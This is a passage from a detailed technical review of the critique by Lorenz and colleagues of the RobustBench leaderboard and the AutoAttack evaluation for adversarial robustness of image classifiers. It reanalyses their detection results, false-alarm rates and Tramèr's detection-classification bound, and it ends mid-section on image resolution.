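# Do RobustBench and AutoAttack measure real adversarial robustness? The critique by Lorenz and colleagues and the debate around it

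## What RobustBench and AutoAttack measure

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes such as "cat" or "truck". It ranks them by adversarial robustness, meaning how often a classifier still gives the right answer after someone has slightly altered the picture to make it fail. AutoAttack is the software that alters the pictures, using four attacks that run one after another with fixed settings. In December 2021 Lorenz, Strassel, Keuper and Keuper argued that this combination is a poor guide to robustness in practice, because AutoAttack's changes are unrealistically strong and easy to detect, and results on very small images may not carry over to larger ones.

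### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. An attacker who could change a picture without limit could replace a cat with a truck, so researchers cap the size of the change at a perturbation budget, ε. They usually measure that size with the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value.

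A colour image stores each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may change each number by at most 8, about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. ε is a fraction because the software rescales pixel values to run from 0 to 1. The attacker may change every number in the image at once. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 such numbers.

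The ℓ2 norm instead measures total change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on the same small images, an attacker can change every value equally by up to about 2.3/255, or change a single value by half its range.

A budget is one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows and may change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, assumes a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model, including its weights. Such an attacker can compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would most increase the model's error.

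The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images and teaches the model to classify the attacked versions correctly. This lowers accuracy on unattacked images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the adversarially trained models on RobustBench with normally trained models of the same or a closely related design. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, the adversarially trained models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unattacked images.

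### Robust accuracy and why attacks overstate it

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right whichever permitted perturbation the attacker picks. For a classifier f and n test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ:

robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

Here δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖ is its size, and the bracket is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an image scores 0 if any perturbation within the budget causes a misclassification.

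Researchers cannot check every perturbation. Even if values change only in whole steps of 1/255, a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each of an image's 3,072 values. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard (no known method solves all cases efficiently) even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore run an attack, which searches for a perturbation that fools the model. If it finds one, the model fails on that image, but if it finds none, the image may be safe or the search may have been too weak. The score after any attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and further attacks can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

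Mathematical proof supplies a lower bound as well for a few models. The RobustBench leaderboard includes a small network whose developers can prove that it withstands every allowed perturbation on 32.24% of images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a 0.4-point range. Few entries have bounds this close, and the reliability of most figures depends on the strength of the attack used.

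### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack builds on projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly computes the gradient, shifts every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the model's error, and trims any change that exceeds the allowed limit. The attack's success depends heavily on the step size, and a poor choice can make a weak model look strong. AutoAttack uses a variant called APGD, which adjusts the step size automatically as it runs.

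AutoAttack first runs APGD with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct class. The model computes its probabilities from raw class scores called logits. If a developer multiplies all the logits by a large number, the model's answers stay the same, but its probabilities go almost to 0 or 1. The gradient then nearly vanishes and the search stalls.

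APGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, which runs next, avoids that problem. Writing z_y for the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the largest and third-largest logits, the loss is

−(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Multiplying all the logits by the same number scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss does not change. The loss is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the image.

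The next attack, targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), searches for the smallest perturbation that moves the image into a chosen wrong class. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and the chosen class as locally flat, steps towards it, and repeatedly pulls the result back towards the original image. The attack succeeds if the perturbation it finds is within ε.

Square Attack, the last in the sequence, is a black-box attack, meaning it uses only the model's outputs. It randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that move the outputs towards an error. Because it doesn't use gradients, it can find errors in models whose gradients mislead the other three attacks.

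Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues show a shortened run in the documentation of the *RobustBench* software package, on 50 CIFAR-10 images and an adversarially trained model. The model classified 46 of the 50 correctly before any attack. APGD with cross-entropy loss broke 19 of these and APGD with the logit-ratio loss broke one more, for a robust accuracy of 26 in 50, or 52%. An ordinary PGD attack on the same images had left 29 correctly classified, or 58%, so the weaker attack overstated the model's robustness by three images.

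### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

APGD is a fixed-budget attack, which means it raises the model's error as far as it can while keeping the change to the image within a set limit, ε. It doesn't try to keep the change small, so the result is usually close to that limit. In the documentation's run, the largest change to a pixel value was 0.03137, or 8/255, which is the full ε.

A minimum-norm attack seeks the smallest change to an input that causes a misclassification. FAB is one, as are the older attacks DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. DeepFool steps repeatedly towards the nearest class boundary and stops after crossing it. Carlini-Wagner minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that applies while the model still classifies the input correctly.

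Suppose the nearest misclassified version of an image is 1/255 away. A good minimum-norm attack returns an image with changes of about 1/255, while APGD at ε = 8/255 will probably return one with changes up to eight times as large. Perfect attacks of both kinds would still produce the same robust accuracy, because an image fails at budget ε exactly when its smallest successful perturbation is no larger than ε. But the size of the changes matters for detection, since larger changes give a detector (a separate test that tries to flag attacked inputs) more to pick up.

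Including FAB does little to narrow this difference, because AutoAttack runs FAB only on the images that survive both rounds of APGD. On a normally trained model, where AutoAttack reduces accuracy to 0%, usually few or no images survive that long, so nearly all its adversarial examples are fixed-budget ones.

### The rules of the leaderboard

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench because published defences kept turning out weaker than their developers had reported. By their count, the field had more than 3,000 papers, and it was often unclear which defences made a model more robust and which only made the usual attacks fail. They therefore ran the same strong attack on every model themselves, regardless of the developers' own results. A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, though entries without the model can be listed temporarily and marked as unverified.

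The leaderboard uses three image datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and images the same size as CIFAR-10's, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes and much larger photographs. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The leaderboard's makers took these values from earlier work, which chose them so that the perturbation should not change the correct label. A smaller CIFAR-10 ranking uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and other rankings cover natural corruptions such as fog, which involve no attacker. Most attention has gone to the small images. Bunzel counted 98 robust models in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ranking, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet.

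Croce and colleagues admit only models that meet three conditions. First, a model must generally have non-zero gradients. This excludes, for instance, defences that round the input so coarsely that a small change doesn't affect the output, which leaves gradient-based attacks with no direction to follow. Second, it must be deterministic, because a model with random parts can give different answers to the same input, which would require a different definition of robust accuracy. Third, it must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying, because computing gradients through that process is very difficult or takes an extreme amount of computation. Croce and colleagues exclude these kinds of defences because they often hinder gradient-based attacks without adding much robustness, and no standard test evaluates them reliably. They concede that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard and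 say they will lift them if such a test appears.

AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples even on models that RobustBench admits. A CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and much of the drop came from Square Attack, the last attack it runs. This was suspicious because Square Attack doesn't use gradients, and attacks that do should be at least as strong. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. They then added a check that automatically flags a result as potentially unreliable if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved.

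They also invite outsiders to submit stronger evaluations, especially adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. A separate column gives the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced, and models are ranked by that figure. The corrections can be large. One model fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when evaluators also tried perturbations computed on the older model it was built from. MeanSparse had the highest AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10, 75.28%, but dropped to 73.10% and second place after an attack that replaced part of its gradient computation with an approximation. The automatic flag had not gone off for MeanSparse, so the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that an AutoAttack score is accurate.

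### Scores in 2021 and 2026

In October 2021, two months before the critique appeared, the best CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ budget had a robust accuracy of 66.56%, according to Croce and colleagues. On 2 April 2026, the best on the RobustBench leaderboard was 73.71%, for a network whose developers had added 300 million synthetic images to its training data. That network classified 93.68% of unattacked images correctly. The lowest-ranked network, which was trained normally, scored 94.78% on unattacked images and 0.0% under attack. For CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench was 42.66% on 3 April 2026.

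The highest AutoAttack score on ImageNet that Bunzel found on the leaderboard in July 2026 was 62.12%. That figure comes from AutoAttack alone, and the model's best known accuracy may be lower. Stronger models exist outside the ranking. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack for a model with one billion parameters trained on a billion images.

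All these scores are for classifiers, which Croce and colleagues define as models that compute one score per class for an image and choose the class with the highest score. Such a model cannot reject an input. Putting a detector in front of the classifier would not change the classifier's robust accuracy, even if the detector caught every attacked image. The normally trained network at the bottom of the CIFAR-10 table would still score 0.0%.

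## What Lorenz and colleagues tested and found

The critique assumes that a practical system, unlike the classifiers on RobustBench, could screen its inputs and discard those that look tampered with. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue as follows:

1. At ε = 8/255, even a simple detector catches almost every image that AutoAttack has altered.
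2. Other attacks fool an undefended model about as often, and the same detector misses far more of their images.
3. Gradient-based attacks become easier to detect as image resolution rises, so results on small images such as CIFAR-10's do not carry over to larger ones.
4. Therefore robust accuracy under AutoAttack on small images is a poor guide to robustness in practice, and so severe a benchmark may hold back defences that would be useful.

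Lorenz and colleagues conclude cautiously that the current setting "might hamper" the development of practical methods. They also anticipate the objection that a perturbation budget of 8/255 is too large, and claim that AutoAttack does worse than other attacks even at the ε that suits it best.

### The SpectralDefense detector

The detector came from the same research group. Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*, looked for traces of an attack in the Fourier transform of an image, which describes the image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of brightness to fine stripes. For one colour channel X of an N-by-N image, the coefficient of the wave with frequencies l and k is

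F(l, k) = Σ e^(−2πi(lm + kn)/N) · X(m, n), summed over all pixel positions (m, n)

Each coefficient is a complex number. Its magnitude, √(Re² + Im²), measures how strongly that wave is present, and its phase gives the position of the wave's crests. The detector receives one magnitude for each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values.

Frequencies help because an attack adapts its changes to each picture. The changes look random pixel by pixel, but they shift the strengths of the waves in a similar way from one picture to the next. In a later doctoral thesis, *Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, Lorenz averaged AutoAttack's changes over 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found no obvious pattern in the pixels but a clear one in the frequencies. Harder and colleagues found that the middle frequencies held most of the evidence, and that the lowest or highest quarter alone was of little use.

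Harder and colleagues tested their detector on VGG-16, an older image classifier, using about 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. They trained it separately for each attack on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The detector was right 93.6% of the time for PGD, but only 59.0% for DeepFool and 54.7% for Carlini-Wagner, compared with 50% for guessing. They attribute the difference to DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner keeping their changes as small as possible.

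They therefore built another version that examines the network's feature maps, the grids of numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer. DeepFool attacks leave clearer traces in deeper layers. Detection accuracy rose to 72.0% for DeepFool and 69.9% for Carlini-Wagner when the detector used the magnitudes of the feature maps' Fourier coefficients, and to 86.1% and 86.8% when it used the phases instead. So by early 2021 the group had a detector that caught most of the attacks that the later critique described as hard to detect. Harder and colleagues left open how well any of these detectors would withstand an adaptive attack.

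Lorenz, Harder and colleagues applied the approach to AutoAttack in a July 2021 workshop paper, *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*. They offered detection as an alternative to adversarial training. At ε = 8/255, the detector that used only the images reached 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on ImageNet. The version that used feature maps reached 100% and 98.7%. The critique followed in December and used this success as an argument against the benchmark.

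### Measuring success against a detector

To take account of detection, Lorenz and colleagues replaced robust accuracy with a different measure. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images on which an attack fools the classifier. The attack success rate under detection (ASRD) also requires the altered image to get past the detector:

ASRD = ASR × miss rate

The miss rate is the share of attacked images that the detector fails to detect. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 1/255, for example, AutoAttack fooled the classifier on 56.39% of images and one detector missed 26.33% of the attacked images, which gives an ASRD of 14.85%. A low ASRD can mean that the attack rarely works or that the detector usually catches it. In a test with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, random guessing misses about half of the attacked ones, so if an attack always fools the classifier, an ASRD near 50% means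 that the detector does little better than guessing.

Lorenz and colleagues used two kinds of detector. The black-box detector takes only the image as input, and the white-box detector also takes feature maps from selected layers of the network. These terms describe the detector's inputs, not what the attacker knows. Both detectors use the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients but not the phases, which had given Harder and colleagues their best results on the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10. The image is then classified as clean or attacked by either logistic regression, which computes a probability from a weighted sum of the magnitudes, or a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

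Lorenz and colleagues attacked a normally trained WideResNet-28-10, a network design that many leaderboard entries used. They compared AutoAttack with five other attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step along the gradient, the basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps, and PGD does the same from a random starting point. The other two, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, are minimum-norm attacks. They ran with no limit on perturbation size, so their success rates count perturbations of any size.

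The images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits that the network had to classify by four hair colours. Lorenz and colleagues shrank the ImageNet and CelebA-HQ images to 32, 64 and 128 pixels a side, which gave eight test sets in all. For each attack they drew 1,500 samples at random. The reported miss rates differ by multiples of a third of a percentage point, which implies that each is based on about 300 attacked test images. For a miss rate near 50%, sampling error alone would then have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

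### Results at the standard budget

With the black-box random forest, and AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, the ASRD figures were as follows.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 px | ImageNet, 64 px | ImageNet, 128 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.00% | 0.33% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| BIM | 0.00% | 12.67% | 3.33% | 1.33% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 11.67% | 4.33% | 2.67% |
| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 11.00% | 4.33% | 0.67% |
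| DeepFool | 53.33% | 53.00% | 48.33% | 51.67% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 42.67% | 48.33% | 46.00% | 41.33% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every AutoAttack test image but did little better than chance on DeepFool's. Without a detector, AutoAttack, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner all fooled the network on 100% of images, so their ASRDs differ only because of detection. AutoAttack's results closely match those of PGD and BIM, which suggests that the detector picks up something common to attacks that push the perturbation towards a fixed limit.

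Detection was less reliable elsewhere. Logistic regression on the images alone missed 7% of AutoAttack's images on CIFAR-10, but 29.33% on ImageNet and 31.67% on CelebA-HQ, both at 32 pixels. Even the random forest missed 21.67% on the 32-pixel CelebA-HQ portraits. The white-box detector came much closer to the "close to perfect" detection that Lorenz and colleagues describe. With a random forest, it missed at most 0.33% of AutoAttack's images on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and all three sizes of ImageNet, but 9.67% on the 32-pixel portraits.

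The white-box detector performed poorly against the minimum-norm attacks. On CIFAR-10 it missed 47.00% of DeepFool images and 40.67% of Carlini-Wagner images. Harder and colleagues had detected these attacks considerably better using feature-map magnitudes, though on a different network and with far more training images. These miss rates therefore apply only to this detector with this amount of training, and a better one might catch many more.

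### Image resolution

AutoAttack's ASRD on ImageNet fell from 11.00% at 32 pixels to 4.33% at 64 and 0.67% at 128. PGD and BIM showed the same decline, while DeepFool stayed near 50% and Carlini-Wagner fell only from 48.33% to 41.33%. On CelebA-HQ, AutoAttack's ASRD fell from 21.67% to 5.67% and then to zero.

Resolution cannot be the only factor. CIFAR-10 images are also 32 pixels a side, yet the detector caught every AutoAttack image there, while it missed some on ImageNet even at 128 pixels. The content of the images and the network's training evidently matter too.

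The trend also depends on the budget. At ε = 4/255, AutoAttack's ASRD on ImageNet fell from 27.32% at 32 pixels to 17.00% at 128, a much smaller relative decline. At 1/255 it showed no clear trend, at 48.84%, 54.64% and 47.33% for the three sizes. On CelebA-HQ at 2/255 it rose with resolution, from 34.59% to 45.68% to 53.67%. Most of that rise came from the attack fooling the classifier more often on larger portraits, since the detector's performance was close to chance at every size. The measurements support a narrower claim than the paper makes, namely that the black-box detector benefits from higher resolution when AutoAttack uses a large budget.

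### AutoAttack at smaller budgets

Lorenz and colleagues repeated the AutoAttack tests at budgets of 4/255, 2/255, 1/255 and 0.5/255. A smaller budget makes the attack harder to detect but also less likely to fool the classifier, so ASRD usually peaks at an intermediate budget. On CIFAR-10 with the black-box random forest, ASRD rose from 0% at 8/255 to 0.33% at 4/255, 9.75% at 2/255 and 14.85% at 1/255. It then fell to 9.56% at 0.5/255, where AutoAttack fooled the classifier on only 23.14% of images.

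The next table compares AutoAttack's highest ASRD at any tested budget with the two minimum-norm attacks, again for the black-box random forest.

| Images | AutoAttack, best ε | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.85% (1/255) | 53.33% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.18% (1/255) | 46.00% | 10.33% |
| ImageNet, 32 px | 48.84% (1/255) | 53.00% | 48.33% |
| ImageNet, 64 px | 54.64% (1/255) | 48.33% | 46.00% |
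| ImageNet, 128 px | 47.33% (1/255) | 51.67% | 41.33% |
| CelebA-HQ, 32 px | 37.46% (4/255) | 52.00% | 52.33% |
| CelebA-HQ, 64 px | 45.68% (2/255) | 55.00% | 47.33% |
| CelebA-HQ, 128 px | 53.67% (2/255) | 46.67% | 49.00% |

The claim that AutoAttack scores lower than its rivals even at its best ε clearly holds on CIFAR-10 and the small CelebA-HQ portraits, but not in general. AutoAttack scored higher than both rivals on ImageNet at 64 pixels and CelebA-HQ at 128, and higher than Carlini-Wagner on three more test sets. The CIFAR-100 result deserves little weight because the detector achieved its low miss rate on Carlini-Wagner only by also flagging most clean images.

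Several of these leads are too small to count as wins. On ImageNet at 32 pixels, AutoAttack's advantage over Carlini-Wagner is about two images out of 300. Choosing the best of five budgets after seeing the results also makes AutoAttack look slightly better than it is. It is safer to say that on ImageNet, at 1/255, the black-box detector could hardly tell AutoAttack's, DeepFool's or Carlini-Wagner's images from clean ones. At that budget, AutoAttack still fooled the undefended network on more than 99% of images, so it lost almost none of its effectiveness.

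The white-box detector's results support the original claim much better. With a random forest, AutoAttack's best ASRD ranged from 13.79% on ImageNet to 40.51% on CelebA-HQ, both at 128 pixels, and was lower than DeepFool's and Carlini-Wagner's on all eight test sets. AutoAttack also ranked last on every set with logistic regression on the same feature maps. Whether AutoAttack is unusually easy to detect at small budgets therefore depends on whether the detector has access to the network's internals.

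### Inconsistencies and the claim about human observers

Some of the CelebA-HQ figures differ between the paper's two appendix tables. For 128-pixel portraits at 8/255, the main comparison gives a black-box random-forest ASRD of 0.00%, while the table of budgets gives 23.00%. The table of budgets also contains a row with the same numbers as the main comparison's 8/255 row, but labels it 4/255. The labels of two rows in the table of budgets were probably swapped, because as printed they imply that halving the perturbation made it easier to detect. If that table were right, AutoAttack's ASRD on CelebA-HQ would not fall steadily as resolution increases. The tables also differ for 64-pixel portraits at 8/255, giving 5.67% and 2.67%, but this does not affect the argument.

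A larger discrepancy concerns the claim that people can detect the attacks. The abstract for the AAAI workshop of February 2022 and the one in the preprint's online listing both claim near-perfect detection by "simple detection algorithms and human observers". The latest version, dated February 2024, drops the human observers from its abstract and reports no test in which people looked at the images. Lorenz and colleagues still suggest in the discussion that AutoAttack changes images "beyond reasonable class boundaries" even at lower ε, which would mean that the original label no longer fits. But they tested only whether a statistical classifier could flag an altered image, so their experiments don't show whether a person would still recognise what was in it.

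## Whether the detection results support the conclusion

The experiments show that a detector trained to recognise AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 catches nearly all of the attack's images on a network with no other defence. But the conclusion is about a ranking of robust models, which do not reject any inputs. To reach that conclusion, Lorenz and colleagues have to assume that their results also hold for robust models, for attackers who know about the detector, and for larger images.

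### The network had no defence

Lorenz and colleagues attacked only normally trained networks, which can be fooled by very small changes. On their CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack already succeeded on 94.41% of images with a budget of 2/255, so 8/255 is several times the budget necessary for most images.

An adversarially trained network of the same design withstands much more. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that AutoAttack fooled one such network on 16.7% of images at 4/255. *Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) reports 32.2% at 8/255 for a network with the same published defence. On the other two-thirds of images, DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner would probably have to change at least one pixel value by more than 8/255 to fool the network. The tiny changes that got these attacks past the detector would mostly fail to fool this network.

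The critique doesn't test how well a detector detects attacks on robust models. In their 2021 workshop paper, Lorenz and colleagues listed combining detection with adversarial training as an open question. *A Statistical Defense Approach for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives some reason for optimism. Its detector, which works differently, generally did better on adversarially trained classifiers, but most of the gain was on FGSM, the simplest attack, and results on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner were poorer.

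Lorenz and colleagues could reply that an undefended network with a detector is an alternative to adversarial training, and that RobustBench leaves it out. That's a fair complaint. But to show that the leaderboard misleads people about the models it does rank, they would need to put detectors in front of several of those models and find that their ranking changes.

### AutoAttack was close to plain PGD

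On an undefended network, AutoAttack's first attack, APGD, succeeds on almost every image. Wang and colleagues ran APGD alone at 4/255 against four normally trained networks, one on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. It succeeded on 100% of images for three of them and 99.9% for the other. At 8/255, almost no images would have been left for FAB and Square Attack, which explains why AutoAttack's results closely match those of PGD and BIM.

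The later attacks add little on most robust models too. Melis and colleagues switched parts of AutoAttack on and off and counted how many of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each version broke. On the robust network described above, APGD with cross-entropy loss broke 28.6%. Adding APGD with a logit-ratio loss that targets specific wrong classes raised this to 32.2%. FAB and Square Attack then added at most 0.1 percentage points, although they increased the number of model evaluations per image from about 1,440 to 6,680. They added at most 0.2 points on two other robust models. Square Attack made a large difference only on the defence by Xiao and colleagues, where it raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5% in one configuration, because that defence's gradients mislead the other attacks.

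Lorenz and colleagues had themselves tested the four attacks separately in the workshop paper. They reported detection as an F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

A perfect detector scores 100%, and one that flags every image scores 66.7% if half the test images are attacked. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Lorenz and colleagues found that logistic regression on the images alone scored 94% and 91% for the two versions of APGD, but 64% for Square Attack and 60% for FAB.

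AutoAttack therefore already contains a minimum-norm attack, FAB, that this detector can barely recognise, but APGD runs first and leaves FAB no images to attack. The order of the attacks doesn't affect robust accuracy, because an image fails if any of them breaks it. Running FAB first would give the same score, but the images it broke would be much harder to detect. So easy detection depends mostly on which successful image AutoAttack returns, and it has no bearing on whether the score is right.

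The comparison with DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner also varies both the attack method and the size of the changes to the image. Wang and colleagues examined 1,000 AutoAttack images and found that 70.43% of the changes to individual values were exactly as large as the budget allowed. To isolate the effect of the attack method, a comparison with these minimum-norm attacks would have to use changes of the same size.

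The tests at smaller budgets do this only roughly. On ImageNet at 1/255, AutoAttack's images were about as hard for the black-box detector to catch as those from the other two attacks, which suggests that perturbation size was the main cause there. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack's images were still much easier to detect, but using a single budget for every image puts it at a disadvantage, since some images are misclassified at 0.5/255 and others need 2/255 or more.

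The published figures allow an estimate of how AutoAttack would do if it used the smallest tested budget that works for each CIFAR-10 image. If the detector's miss rate at each budget also applies to the images for which that budget is the smallest that works, AutoAttack's ASRD with the black-box random forest would be about 22%, up from 14.85% at the best single budget. DeepFool's was 53.33%. Lorenz and colleagues are therefore still partly right, because on CIFAR-10 the difference in perturbation size, at least as coarsely as these budgets measure it, doesn't fully explain why AutoAttack is easier to detect.

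### False alarms

ASRD ignores clean images, so a detector that rejected everything would score a perfect 0%. In the critique, logistic regression on the images alone did this for DeepFool on 128-pixel ImageNet images. It had a miss rate of 0% and an F1 score of 66.67%, which means that it flagged every clean image as well. Lorenz and colleagues marked the ASRD for this entry as missing.

They don't report false alarms, but rearranging the F1 formula recovers them:

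false alarms = 2 × caught × (1/F1 − 1) − missed

The counts below are for AutoAttack at 8/255 and the random forest detectors. They come from this formula, assuming that each test used 300 attacked and 300 clean images. Each result is within a few hundredths of a whole number, which suggests that the assumption is right.

| Images | Clean images flagged, black-box | Clean images flagged, white-box |
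|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 23 of 300 (7.7%) | 19 of 300 (6.3%) |
| ImageNet, 32 px | 102 of 300 (34.0%) | 1 of 300 (0.3%) |
| ImageNet, 64 px | 118 of 300 (39.3%) | 2 of 300 (0.7%) |
| ImageNet, 128 px | 99 of 300 (33.0%) | 10 of 300 (3.3%) |
| CelebA-HQ, 32 px | 98 of 300 (32.7%) | 40 of 300 (13.3%) |

To reach an ASRD of 0.67% on 128-pixel ImageNet images, the black-box detector rejected a third of clean images. If one image in 1,000 were attacked, it would raise about 330 false alarms for each attack it caught. On CIFAR-10 it would raise about 77. It rejected 7.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images, which is close to the 7.6 percentage points of accuracy that Bunzel found were lost with adversarial training, so the detector has no obvious advantage on clean images.

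The workshop paper's headline figure of 99.3% "detection accuracy" for the black-box detector on ImageNet has the same problem. It is the share of attacked images that the detector caught. By the same calculation, the detector also flagged about 86 of 300 clean images, so it was right about 85% of the time overall.

The white-box detector's results rebut much of this objection. On ImageNet, it caught almost every AutoAttack image and flagged at most 10 of 300 clean ones. False alarms also don't explain the contrast with minimum-norm attacks. On CIFAR-10, the black-box random forest trained on DeepFool flagged 140 of 300 attacked images and 126 of 300 clean ones, so its performance was close to guessing.

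### Attackers who know about the detector

Lorenz and colleagues trained a separate detector on examples of each attack and tested it on more examples of the same attack. Someone defending a real system can't expect the attacks they face to match the training examples so closely. The workshop paper left open how well the detectors would work on new attacks.

Results with another detector suggest that AutoAttack is not easy to detect in general. Wang and colleagues trained MagNet on a mixture of seven attacks, including APGD, and set it to reject 5% of clean images. It flagged only 10.6% of AutoAttack's CIFAR-10 images at 4/255. At the same budget, Lorenz and colleagues' black-box random forest flagged 99.67%, although by the calculation above it also flagged about 16% of clean images.

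An attacker who knows about a detector can look for changes that fool both it and the classifier. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that resisting such an attacker is about as hard as building a robust classifier. Suppose a classifier with a detector accepts an image x and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version of x within distance ε. Then the system can be turned into a classifier that cannot reject and that correctly labels every version of x within ε/2.

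Given an image z, the new classifier returns the system's label if the system accepts z. If the system rejects z, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and returns the system's label for that image. If it finds none, it guesses.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has changed x into z, with a change no larger than ε/2.

1. The original image x is within ε/2 of z, and the system accepts it, so the search always finds at least one accepted image.
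2. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of z, and z is within ε/2 of x. By the triangle inequality, that image is within ε of x.
3. The system labels every accepted image within ε of x correctly, so the label is correct.

The search would take far too long in practice, but it needs no more training data than the original detector. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. A detector that implies a far better classifier than anyone has built therefore deserves suspicion.

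Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best available. One CIFAR-10 detector, for example, had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% for ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best existing one achieved 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. Many detectors later failed against attackers who knew of them.

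For detectors that report only error rates, Tramèr uses a cautious lower bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − false-alarm rate − miss rate − ordinary error rate

The bound treats the miss rate on a fixed attack as if it were the miss rate on the worst possible attack. The critique's CIFAR-10 network had a 13% error rate on clean images. With the false alarms calculated above, the bound at 8/255 is 79.3% for the black-box detector and 80.3% for the white-box one. Each figure implies a slow classifier with the same robust accuracy at 4/255. Tramèr gives about 79% as the best real result at that distance without extra data. The implied accuracies are close to that result, so the detection results are not suspicious by this test.

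This depends on the network being rather inaccurate to begin with. In the workshop paper, Lorenz and colleagues trained the same design to 94% accuracy and reported fewer false alarms. With those figures, the same calculation gives 90% to 92% at 4/255, far above 79%.

The ImageNet results look suspicious in both papers. On 128-pixel images, the white-box random forest's implied robust accuracy at 4/255 is 62% or 73%, depending on which of two stated test accuracies, 66% or 77%, applies to that size. The workshop paper's white-box detector, tested on ordinary ImageNet images, implies about 71%. The best robust ImageNet classifiers that Tramèr cites achieved 55% at 1/255 and 30% at 5/255. In 2026, the leaderboard's best AutoAttack score was still only 62.12%, and the billion-parameter model outside the leaderboard reached 71.0%. It is hard to believe that a normally trained network with a simple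 statistical test had matched that by 2021. More likely, the detector would miss many images from an attacker who took it into account. The black-box detector's implied accuracy on 128-pixel images, between 32% and 43%, is not suspiciously high, but only because the detector raised so many false alarms.

Lorenz and colleagues can reasonably argue that they didn't need a secure detector. They describe the detector as a way to measure the size of the perturbations that RobustBench imposes, and a simple test is good enough for that. But they also say that detection ends up "almost entirely preventing successful attacks in practice", and this claim requires the detector to withstand attackers who adapt to it. If AutoAttack is unrealistic because it ignores detectors, the natural remedy is an attack that tries to avoid them, which would make the benchmark harder.

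### Why resolution seems to matter

At a fixed ε, an attack on a larger image makes a larger total change. An N-by-N colour image has 3N² values, so the largest possible ℓ2 change is

ε × √(3N²)

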